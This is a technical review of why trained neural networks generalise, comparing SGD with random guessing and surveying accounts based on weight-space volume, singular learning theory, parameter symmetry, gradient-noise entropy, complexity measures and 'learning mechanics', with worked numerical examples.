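Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement between guessing and SGD to SGD's starting weights. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, guessing averaged 82.8% test accuracy and SGD averaged 83.6%. With the starting scale that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%.

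The scale of the weights does not affect guessing, because multiplying a ReLU layer by a positive number does not change which class the network picks. It does affect SGD, because large weights produce large outputs, which make the loss tiny once every label is right. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops improving while the margin is still small. When Peleg and Hein used the better scale and started SGD from networks they had found by guessing, SGD improved test accuracy in almost every case, even though these networks already classified every training image correctly.

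They also varied the networks' width and depth. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD but not when found by guessing, and width hardly changed the chance that a random network fitted the data. This suggests that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Deeper networks generalised worse when found by guessing, and worse or no differently when trained with SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. These experiments used at most 32 training images, so they don't show that depth is harmful in general.

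### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

Guess and check has a Bayesian interpretation. The distribution that generates the guesses is a prior, and the networks that pass the check are samples from the posterior, which is the prior restricted to weights that fit the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2020) compared this posterior with SGD one function at a time, where a function is a particular way of labelling the test examples. For each function, the paper estimated the probability that SGD would find it and its probability under the posterior.

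Across standard networks and datasets, the probability that SGD finds a function correlated well with the function's posterior probability, and a tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. Mingard et al. concluded that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias, and treated differences between optimisers as second-order effects. Peleg and Hein object that the estimate of the posterior relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks. Large differences in accuracy are also possible despite a strong correlation. Function probabilities vary by many orders of magnitude, so SGD could find a good function ten times as often as sampling from the posterior would, with little effect on the correlation.

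*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a reason to expect SGD to resemble posterior sampling. A posterior sample lands in a given minimum with probability proportional to that minimum's evidence, which is roughly the prior-weighted volume of its low-loss region. SGD would sample in the same way if its noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, but the section on mini-batches showed that its strength varies with both direction and position.

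### Many copies of a small network

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, by Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), proves that guessing a network's weights at random can generalise. Suppose a small "teacher" network produces the labels, and we guess the weights of a much wider "student" until the student fits the data. If a random student has probability p of computing exactly the same function as the teacher, guessing takes at most about 1/p attempts on average, because such a student always fits the data.

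A student with an error rate above ε fits N independent examples with probability at most e^(−εN). The chance that any of the first 1/p students has such an error rate and still fits the data is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p, which is small once N is well above log(1/p)/ε. The number of examples needed depends on p rather than directly on the number of weights.

For example, if networks have 20 inputs and weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1, a teacher with 5 hidden neurons has 105 weights and a student with 1,000 has 21,000. The student copies the teacher when 5 of the student's neurons have the teacher's weights and the other 995 have an output weight of zero. That fixes 1,100 weights and leaves 19,900 free, so at least 3^19,900 settings of the student's weights copy the teacher. The theorem then guarantees an error below 10% with 99% probability from about 12,200 examples. A standard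 bound that counts all possible students would need about 230,000.

With 20,000 examples, only about 10⁻⁵⁷ of the students that fit the data have an error above 10%. This holds for all but a similarly tiny fraction of training sets. The guarantee weakens as the student gets wider, because every extra neuron must be switched off. Another 1,000 neurons would raise the number of examples needed by about 11,000.

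The argument assumes noise-free labels and, in its main form, weights restricted to a finite set of values. If weights can take any value, the probability that an output weight is exactly zero is zero, so exact copies have no volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, therefore count networks close enough to a copy that their outputs barely change. For a ReLU teacher of width w and depth d, and a student of width W and depth D, they show that the error is at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples. With w = 10, d = 3 and W = 1,000, wdWD is about 3% of the number of weights in the student.

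Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels. Their proof adds narrow spikes to the teacher at the mislabelled points, which gives a fairly small network that fits all the labels, so the counting argument still works. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error is at most of order Wε for suitable sample sizes and depths. With W = 1,000 neurons per layer, this bound is uninformative unless fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

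Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, show that the error can reach exactly zero with a finite number of examples. Each new example generally removes one dimension from the set of weights that fit the data but compute the wrong function. Once that set has fewer dimensions than the set of correct weights, a random solution is correct with probability one. This needs at most

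(number of weights) − (dimension of the set of correct weights) + 1

examples. A linear model with two coefficients has a single correct setting, so the bound is 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. If each coefficient is a product uv, there are four weights, but the correct ones form a two-dimensional surface, and the bound is still 3. For deep linear networks, the bound is one more than the teacher's number of weights, however large the student is. The theorem requires noise-free data and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU.

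### When guessing fails

Alexander and colleagues proved that guessing gets worse with width and better with depth when the task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements and the matrix is written as a product of random factors. As the factors get wider, the entries of the product approach independent Gaussian numbers. In the limit, the measurements give no information about the rest of the matrix, so a guess that fits the data is no better than one that ignores it. Gradient descent from small weights, by contrast, provably recovers the matrix in the two-layer linear case.

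This doesn't contradict the narrow-teacher argument, in which the number of examples has to grow with the student's width. Alexander and colleagues keep the number of examples fixed.

Depth helps because a product of many random matrices is nearly rank one. If the true matrix has rank one, the probability that a guess fits the data but generalises badly falls at least as fast as 1/depth. In experiments on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements, guessing did better with more depth and worse with more width, while gradient descent did well throughout, though somewhat worse with leaky ReLU units. The depth result relies on the architecture's bias matching the true matrix, which may be why extra depth helped here but hurt in the image experiments of Peleg and Hein. The width theorem covers activations such as tanh but not ReLU, and it assumes a fixed tolerance for how closely a guess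 must fit the data.

### More data narrows the gap

Another set of experiments seemed to favour the volume hypothesis. Yang and co-authors (2026) used methods from molecular simulation to estimate the volume of weights at each level of test performance. In many of their models, most low-loss weights did at least as well as those found by carefully tuned SGD. Pakman and colleagues noticed that these experiments used far more training data than the guessing experiments, so they tested training set sizes in between.

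Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or +1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to count the networks at each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and moves less often to combinations it has already visited many times. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the corrections it has built up give the counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

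The table gives the test accuracy (%) of their smallest network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among networks that fit all the training data. Both kinds of gradient training used the Adam optimiser.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
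| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

The comparison covered 12 cases: three architectures, two datasets, and both full-batch and mini-batch training. The gap between gradient training and random sampling narrowed in all 12 as the training set grew from 30 to 300 examples, but in only 8 as it grew from 300 to 600. At 600 examples, the gap was still between 5 and 14 percentage points. Mini-batch noise is unlikely to explain gradient training's advantage, because full-batch training did better than mini-batch training in 16 of 18 comparisons.

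Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as data grow. This would explain why the earlier studies disagreed. The trend is less clear when we compare the ratio of error rates rather than the difference in accuracies. For the MNIST network in the table, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Applying the trend to the datasets that engineers use would also mean extrapolating far beyond 600 examples and two-valued weights.

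### Large regions can hold poor solutions

Other researchers measure the size of the region around individual solutions. This is a weaker test of the volume hypothesis, which concerns all good solutions together, because many small regions can add up to a large volume. Fan and colleagues trained some networks on correct data plus wrongly labelled examples. These networks still fitted the correct data, but they generalised worse and sat in much smaller regions, even when the wrong labels added only about 3% to the dataset. This supports the hypothesis because it suggests why ordinary training rarely finds such solutions.

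But as described earlier, networks trained on far more data also sat in small regions of the small dataset's loss, and they generalised better. So a preference for volume steers training away from both the solutions that memorise wrong labels and the best solutions. Extra data changes this by shrinking the large, poor regions faster than the small, good ones. On MNIST, the farthest the weights could move in a random direction before the loss passed the threshold fell roughly as the number of examples to the power −0.18. A thousand times more data therefore shortens this distance by a factor of about 3.6, which in thousands of dimensions is an enormous loss of volume.

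In modular arithmetic, a task that produces grokking, the region shrank steadily during training while test accuracy rose. The better solution here therefore occupied a smaller region, though volume may still explain why training finds the poor solutions earlier.

### Volume and the learning coefficient

Pakman and colleagues argue that volume cannot be the basic explanation, because whether a solution generalises depends on the true function as well as the training set. They see volume as a consequence of the architecture's simplicity bias, meaning that many more weight settings compute simple functions than complicated ones.

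Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a way to measure this. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls like ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, where λ is called the learning coefficient. At an ordinary minimum, where the loss curves in all d directions, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(det H), where det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. So λ = d/2, and flatness changes only the constant in front. When some directions have no curvature, λ can be smaller, and its effect on the volume grows as ε shrinks.

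The network from the previous section, in which each coefficient is a square, w = θ², shows how. Suppose the true function is (1, 2), and measure the loss on new inputs whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss then grows quadratically in both directions around the minimum, so each direction adds ½ to λ, giving λ = 1. If the true function is (0, 2.5), the loss grows only like θ₁⁴ in the first direction, so that direction adds ¼ and λ = ¾. The sparse function (0, 2.5) has about 8 times the volume of (1, 2) at ε = 10⁻⁴, and about 84 times at ε = 10⁻⁸.

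Sharpness would rank the two functions the other way round, at 10 for the sparse function and 8 for the other, because the largest eigenvalue ignores the direction with no curvature. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, argues on these grounds that broad basins don't fully explain generalisation, and that "overparameterised" networks have fewer effective parameters than weights. In the example, the effective number is 2λ, or 1.5 instead of 2.

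With n training examples, the Bayesian posterior can distinguish differences in loss of about 1/n, so the weight it gives a region falls like n^(−λ), where λ is the region's learning coefficient. As n grows, the posterior therefore increasingly favours the regions with the lowest λ among those that fit the data equally well. These theorems apply to SGD only as far as SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler, and the gap between 82.8% and 96.3% on 16 images shows that it can behave very differently when data are scarce.

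## Has anyone found one principle behind all of them?

The sparse function in the last example had more volume because its first weight, θ₁, is zero. In the network w = θ², changing the sign of θ₁ never changes the function, and zero is the only value of θ₁ that the sign change leaves the same. This sign change is a parameter symmetry, and some researchers propose that such symmetries cause most of the simplicity seen in trained networks. Others look for a common cause in the noise of training, a single measure of complexity, or a general theory of training dynamics.

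### States that training cannot leave

Weights are in a symmetric state if a symmetry leaves them unchanged. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with all their weights, is a symmetry of any standard layer, so the weights are in a symmetric state when two neurons in a layer have identical weights.

Gradient descent cannot leave such a state. Suppose a change g of the weights θ, such as a swap or a change of sign, preserves their length and leaves the loss ℓ on every example unchanged. Then the gradient changes in the same way as the weights, so ∇ℓ(gθ) = g∇ℓ(θ). In a symmetric state gθ = θ, so ∇ℓ(θ) = g∇ℓ(θ). The gradient therefore has the same symmetry as the weights, and a gradient step preserves that symmetry. This is true for each example separately, so it is also true for mini-batches.

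*Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that training from a symmetric state is equivalent to training a smaller model. For example, two identical neurons with four weights each count as four weights instead of eight.

### Two neurons that merge or separate

The earlier task with two modes shows how this limits complexity. The input (1, 0) has target (2, 0), and the input (0, 1) has target (0, 1). Take a linear network with two hidden neurons, each with two input weights and two output weights, and set all four pairs of weights to (1, 0). Together, the two identical neurons fit the strong mode exactly but output zero for the weak one, which leaves a loss of 0.5. The gradient is zero, so training stops there.

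Now tilt the neurons slightly apart, so that the pairs are (1, δ) for the first neuron and (1, −δ) for the second. The first example is still fitted exactly, and the output for the second becomes (0, 2δ²). The loss is ½(1 − 2δ²)², which falls as δ grows. Gradient flow with a weight decay penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² gives

dδ/dt = (1 − λ − 2δ²)δ.

Without weight decay, any tiny difference between the neurons grows until the network has learned the weak mode. If λ is above 1, the difference shrinks instead and the neurons merge. Weight decay also acts on the strong mode, which disappears when λ reaches 2:

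| Weight decay λ | The two neurons | Strong mode learned | Weak mode learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | separate | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | separate | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | merge | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | both go to zero | 0 | 0 |

Noise can have the same effect through stochastic collapse. Suppose η = 0.1, there is no weight decay, and the weak mode's target shifts at random by +5 or −5 at each step. Each step multiplies a small δ by either 1.6 or 0.6. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.96, so δ tends to shrink and the neurons merge, even though the average target has not changed. For small steps, a mode of strength s survives roughly when s > λ + ησ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the noise, so weight decay and noise both raise the same threshold.

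Ziyin and colleagues give an intuitive explanation for why noise favours symmetric states in general. Gradient noise is weaker there, and random motion tends to carry weights towards places where the noise is weak. They say this argument still lacks a formal treatment.

### Which parts are theorems

The theorem describes what happens to weights already in a symmetric state. Ziyin and colleagues add three hypotheses. The first is that training consists mainly of jumps between symmetry classes, with the network gaining complexity when a symmetry breaks and losing it when one returns. The second is that a network ends in the symmetry class whose complexity matches the target. The third is that hierarchical and universal features require parameter symmetry.

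They tested the first hypothesis with five-layer networks of 64 units per layer. One network produced the labels, and a second, with weights starting near zero, learned to imitate it. They tracked 63 pairs of neurons in the second network's first layer and recorded when the two neurons in each pair moved more than a threshold distance apart. The loss fell fastest around these times. This fits the hypothesis, but the neurons started almost identical, so the function could hardly become more complex without some of them separating. The timing therefore does not show that symmetry determined which function the network learned.

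To test the second hypothesis, they varied the task. Noisier labels, weaker inputs and simpler targets all left more neurons nearly identical, and a small transformer behaved the same way. They also trained networks of increasing width to copy 300 random inputs. With weight decay or fresh mini-batches, the rank of the weights stopped growing once the network was wide enough.

The most direct test is to remove the symmetries. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 normally develops neural collapse, in which the features of all images in a class become nearly identical. When Ziyin and colleagues slightly modified the network to remove its permutation symmetries, images of the same class kept clearly different features. The features were still low in rank, but the gaps between the large and small eigenvalues were smaller. So symmetry strengthened the low-rank structure in this network but was not its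 only source.

Ziyin and colleagues also conjecture that any two neurons that still differ after training must be at least a certain distance apart, and that this minimum distance grows with the strength of regularisation. If so, a layer could contain only a limited number of distinct neurons, however wide it is. They prove a special case. In the two-neuron example, the distance goes smoothly to zero as λ approaches 1 from below, so a minimum of this kind cannot hold with the same constants at every strength of regularisation.

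The most serious objection, which the paper lists among its alternative views, is that symmetry alone may not be enough. Most of the paper's examples also need weight decay or noise. A bias can also exist without symmetry. The linear model with x = (1, 2) and target 5 has no parameter symmetry, because any change of w₁ or w₂ changes the function, yet gradient descent from zero still converges to (1, 2) rather than any other solution. Symmetry therefore explains why some networks use few neurons or low-rank layers, but it can't explain the norm bias in linear regression.

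### What gradient flow conserves

Swapping neurons is a discrete symmetry, but many symmetries are continuous. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the continuous symmetries of common network parts. Each of these symmetries can give rise to a quantity that stays constant under gradient flow.

To see why, let Q(θ) be the direction in which the symmetry moves the weights. The loss does not change in that direction, so ∇L·Q = 0. If Q is the gradient of some function C, then C stays constant under gradient flow, because its rate of change is ∇C·(−∇L) = −Q·∇L = 0. For w = uv, the symmetry multiplies u and divides v by the same number, so Q = (u, −v) and C = (u² − v²)/2, which is half the imbalance from the first section.

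| Part of the network | Change that leaves the function the same | What gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron | multiply the input weights by c > 0, divide the output weights by c | squared length of the input weights minus that of the output weights |
| Two linear layers in a row | replace W₁ by AW₁ and W₂ by W₂A⁻¹ | W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ |
| Weights before batch normalisation | multiply them all by c > 0 | their squared length |
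| Weights before a softmax | add the same vector to every row | the sum of the rows |

The query and key matrices in attention behave like the two linear layers.

Conserved quantities make the final weights depend on the starting weights. The single ReLU neuron with output a·relu(b·x), trained on the point (1, 2) with target 5, is an example. If it starts at b = (0.9, 1.8) and a = 0.22, then ‖b‖² − a² is 4, and gradient flow ends at b = (1, 2) and a = 1, where the sharpness is 30. If it starts at b = (0.1, 0.2) and a = 0.22, the conserved quantity is 0, and training ends at b = (0.67, 1.34) and a = 1.5. The neuron computes the same function, but the sharpness is 22.4, the lowest possible. In this example, a balanced start leads to the flattest weights without any noise or large steps.

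Finite steps break the conservation. For w = uv, Aladrah and colleagues prove that the mean square of C shrinks to zero at a fixed w if η²E[g⁴] < 2E[g²], where g is the mini-batch gradient with respect to w. If all the mini-batch gradients have the same size, this condition holds when η times that size is below about 1.4.

Researchers disagree about how much the conservation laws still explain. *Neural Thermodynamics*, the next proposal, argues that they apply only to infinitesimal learning rates, while Simon and colleagues say SGD breaks them weakly and predictably. The answer depends partly on how long training lasts. In the earlier run with label noise, for example, the diagonal network fitted its data long before its starting weights stopped influencing it.

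### Noise and the room to move

In physics, an entropic force pushes a system towards states that can occur in more ways, even if their energy is no lower. Di Carlo and colleagues apply the idea to a valley with loss ½g(y)x², where the curvature g changes with position y along the valley floor. Random noise of equal strength in every direction makes x, the position across the valley, fluctuate with variance inversely proportional to g. Averaging over these fluctuations leaves a push along the floor towards wider parts of the valley, proportional to the slope of log g. In the long run, the time the weights spend at each point is proportional to the valley's width there, so where g is four times as large, the valley is half as wide and they spend half as much time.

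This is a preference for regions with more volume, but SGD's noise is not equal in every direction. With label noise, the size of the fluctuations hardly depends on the curvature, as the section on mini-batches showed, so the push follows the slope of g instead of log g. The push still favours lower curvature, but volume no longer predicts it correctly.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, use "entropy" for something else. They look for a loss on which many tiny steps would have the same effect as one step of SGD. To first order this is the loss with the gradient penalty from the section on mini-batches:

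F = L + γ‖θ‖² + (η/4)·E‖∇ℓ_B‖²,

where γ is the strength of weight decay and ℓ_B is the loss on mini-batch B. They call F the entropic loss and its last term the entropy. They propose that learning algorithms prefer solutions where the mini-batch gradients fluctuate least.

The entropy changes along most continuous symmetries. Any symmetry of L that is also a symmetry of F provably preserves the length of the weights. Swaps and sign changes, which are discrete symmetries of L, are also symmetries of F. The noise therefore drives the weights toward particular settings among all those that compute the same function, but it does not separate neurons that have merged.

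For a ReLU network without weight decay, the theory predicts that every layer ends with the same mean squared gradient. Weight decay alone would give every layer the same squared length. These conditions can lead to different weights. If the single neuron computes the function (5, 0), so that ab = (5, 0), equal lengths mean a = 2.24 and b = (2.24, 0), with sharpness 30. Equal gradients mean a = 1.50 and b = (3.34, 0), with sharpness 22.4. With both weight decay and noise, the theory predicts a compromise. In a two-layer ReLU network, Ziyin and colleagues found that the layers' gradients became more equal as the entropy fell.

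### Small fluctuations instead of flatness

For a model with one output and label noise of variance σ², the mean squared gradient at an interpolating solution is σ² times the trace of the Hessian. The entropy is then (ησ²/4)·tr(H), the same penalty as in the label noise theorems. A preference for small gradient fluctuations therefore includes the preference for flatness as a special case.

With several outputs, the solution with the lowest entropy may not be the flattest, because errors on a noisier output count more toward the entropy. *Neural Thermodynamics* gives a formula for the trace of the Hessian at the lowest-entropy solution of a two-layer linear network that learns to copy two inputs. If both outputs are equally noisy, this trace is the lowest possible. If one output has a hundredth of the other's noise variance, the trace is 2.3 times the lowest possible, and if it has a ten-thousandth,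 the trace is 18 times the lowest possible. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, reach the same conclusion in a model they solve exactly. In that model, SGD is biased toward flat minima only if the label noise is the same for all outputs, and otherwise it can converge to arbitrarily sharp ones. They reproduced the effect in controlled experiments with several architectures, including transformers.

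In the clearest test, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained networks on the seemingly trivial task of outputting their own input, with random noise in the targets. The simplest network computes pqx, where p = 1 + w₁ and q = 1 + w₂. Every pair of weights with pq = 1 solves the task, including w₁ = w₂ = 0. The mean squared gradient on this curve is 4(p² + q²), which is 17 at (p, q) = (2, ½) and 8 at (1, 1). SGD reached the curve quickly, then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the mean squared gradient is lowest.

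When the layers are matrices instead of numbers and the noise differs between outputs, the first layer should stretch each direction by the fourth root of its noise variance, and the second layer should undo this. For example, noise variances of 1.94 and 0.06 would give factors of 1.18 and 0.50. In networks with 16 inputs, SGD learned factors close to the predicted ones. Weight decay moved them closer to 1, as predicted, but they didn't reach it.

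Arditi and colleagues then wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices. In this form, the entropy is lowest only where all the weights are zero, and SGD drove the added part of each layer to zero without weight decay. The network could still represent the same set of functions, so the difference came entirely from how the weights parameterized them.

These are strong tests because the theory predicted specific numbers in advance, but Arditi and colleagues do not prove that SGD converges to the predicted solutions. When the input and noise covariances had different principal directions, some predictions differed from what SGD learned. They say they do not yet understand in general when minimising the entropic loss predicts what SGD does.

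Ziyin and colleagues also report evidence from ordinary training. When they lowered the learning rate of a ResNet-18 at epoch 100, its gradients became larger. They argue that only the entropic loss can explain this, since a smaller learning rate weakens the penalty on large gradients. But a smaller learning rate also raises the limit on sharpness, so the observation does not isolate the effect of the entropy. In some of their runs on a two-layer linear network, the sharpness kept rising late in training while the entropy also rose. They attribute this to higher-order effects of the learning rate, which their first-order theory leaves out.

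The theory doesn't explain the norm and margin biases of gradient flow, which remain when the learning rate goes to zero and the entropy term disappears. In the linear model with x = (1, 2) and target 5, the entropy under label noise is the same at every solution, so it can't explain why training ends at (1, 2). In the diagonal network, the entropy is lowest at (5, 0), while gradient flow from tiny weights ends near (0, 2.5). So gradient fluctuation can unify many effects of noise and step size, but the starting weights and the architecture remain separate causes.

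### One measure of complexity

Another way to unify the biases is to find a single quantity that training keeps small. The main candidates each cover some of the biases, but the evidence that SGD minimises these quantities varies widely.

**Weight norm** has the best support, from the theorems about gradient descent with small steps.

Depth can turn a small weight norm into low rank. The smallest squared norm with which an L-layer linear network can compute a matrix M is

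L·Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/L),

where the sᵢ are the singular values of M. Compare a rank-1 matrix whose only non-zero singular value is 10 with a rank-2 matrix whose two singular values are both 1. With two layers the smallest squared norms are 20 and 4, so the rank-2 matrix is cheaper. With ten layers they are 15.8 and 20, so the rank-1 matrix is cheaper. The order changes at seven layers. As L goes to infinity, every non-zero singular value costs the same, and the squared norm divided by L becomes the rank.

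This unifies small norm and low rank for deep linear networks, but only if training minimises the weight norm. Training with weight decay does this at least approximately. Gradient flow with the squared loss does not always do it, as we saw with the deep diagonal network.

Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that **bottleneck rank**, the number of values that must pass through a function's narrowest step, rises at each saddle. If it does, this account would extend to nonlinear networks, but their theorem covers only the escape from the first saddle.

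**Circuit size** is the number of elementary operations needed to compute a function. Finding the smallest circuit that fits some data is usually a hard discrete search problem. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) connects this problem to a norm on the weights of a residual network. The connection applies to functions for which the circuit size needed to reach an error of ε grows like ε^(−γ) with γ above 2, so reducing the error tenfold takes more than a hundred times as many operations. Jacot calls this regime "Harder than Monte Carlo" because Monte Carlo averaging needs about 1/ε² random samples to reach an error of ε.

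In this regime, the set of functions that circuits of a given size can approximate becomes convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. This lets Jacot define a norm on functions that measures circuit size. A weighted ℓ1 norm of the residual network's weights defines a second norm on functions, and the two norms nearly bound each other. Among networks that fit the data, one with the smallest weighted ℓ1 norm therefore corresponds to a circuit whose size is within a power of 2 of the smallest possible.

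Jacot presents this as a possible explanation for why deep learning works so well. But the theorem describes the network with the smallest norm, so it explains SGD's results only if SGD comes close to minimising that norm. Most of the theorems about gradient descent concern the ℓ2 norm of the weights instead.

**Description length** is the number of bits needed to write down a model and correct its errors. Fifty thousand random labels in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to describe, while a good rule for the true labels might take far fewer. SGD fits both, so it can find a function with a long description when the data require one. Guessing random weights is more directly linked to description length. If a random network computes a certain function with probability p, a code based on the same distribution can describe that function in about −log₂ p bits. The earlier five-neuron teacher,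 which fixed 1,100 three-valued weights in the student, takes at most about 1,740 bits. Guess and check therefore favors short descriptions by construction, but SGD differs from guessing, so the result does not automatically apply to it. Simon and colleagues expect a picture of learning as compression to hold in some form, and say the remaining question is how the architecture and the training process carry out the compression.

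| Measure | Biases it could cover | Has training been shown to minimise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | small norm, large margin, low rank in deep linear networks | exactly in some linear models; up to KKT points in homogeneous classifiers |
| Bottleneck rank | low rank, simple functions first | no; one theorem about the first escape |
| Circuit size | small norm, simple functions | no; a theorem about the smallest-norm network |
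| Description length | simple functions, large volume | no; guess and check favours it |

Vardi and Shamir's theorem on single ReLU neurons also limits which measures could be exact. The number of neurons is compatible with the theorem, but only because it is the same for every solution. A measure that differs between solutions, such as the size of the weights, can at best describe the outcome approximately.

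### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues start from the training process instead of proposing a principle. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging and will resemble the branches of physics that study motion, so they call it learning mechanics. It would describe how weights move during training, focus on coarse quantities such as loss and sharpness, and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They expect an explanation of implicit bias to depend on particular properties of neural networks and natural data, so they do not think a generic statement will be enough.

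Some of the evidence they collect suggests that the biases have common causes. They list small starting weights, greater depth, stronger mini-batch noise and an explicit ℓ2 penalty as factors that all strengthen the tendency to learn the strongest components of a task first. The two-neuron example shows how two of these factors can have the same effect, since noise and weight decay raised the same threshold.

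They also cite evidence that the biases of different architectures overlap. In diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, a convolutional network and a transformer trained on the same data produced nearly identical images from the same starting noise. The weights of two such networks have little in common, so the preference they share must be for certain functions. A complexity measure should explain this kind of result, but the result does not show which measure is the right one.

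They disagree with *Neural Thermodynamics* about which of the optimiser's penalties matters more. They attribute most effects of learning rate and batch size to a penalty on curvature, and describe the penalty on gradient size as an additional, apparently weaker effect. The two penalties are the same for label noise with one output, so the disagreement matters mainly for tasks with unequal noise and for training at the edge of stability. The central flow predicts the path of full-batch training better than any existing theory based on gradient size, but the identity experiments favour gradient fluctuation over flatness.

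The programme includes a bolder claim, the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks approximate infinitely large ones and that finite size usually worsens performance but reduces computation. Simon and colleagues suggest that learning rate and batch size might fit the same picture. They would count the hypothesis as false only if finite-size effects brought a general benefit that no other method could provide, so evidence that noise and large steps can improve generalisation does not by itself refute it. The results of Geiping and colleagues are compatible with the hypothesis because an explicit gradient penalty gave full-batch training the accuracy of SGD in their experiments.

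Simon and colleagues answer the objection that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that large networks to experiment on are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. They accept that the models theorists can solve are primitive compared with large language models, but say partial theories are already useful, for example in predicting how the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider. Some people expect AI to work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues answer that AI is unlikely to do this in isolation, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow. Their doubt about AI working in isolation is a forecast about AI research and doesn't depend on whether learning mechanics is right.

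The objection most relevant to implicit bias is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues think it needs both. The running example supports their view, because the solution that predicts best in that example depends on the true function, which no theory of training provides.
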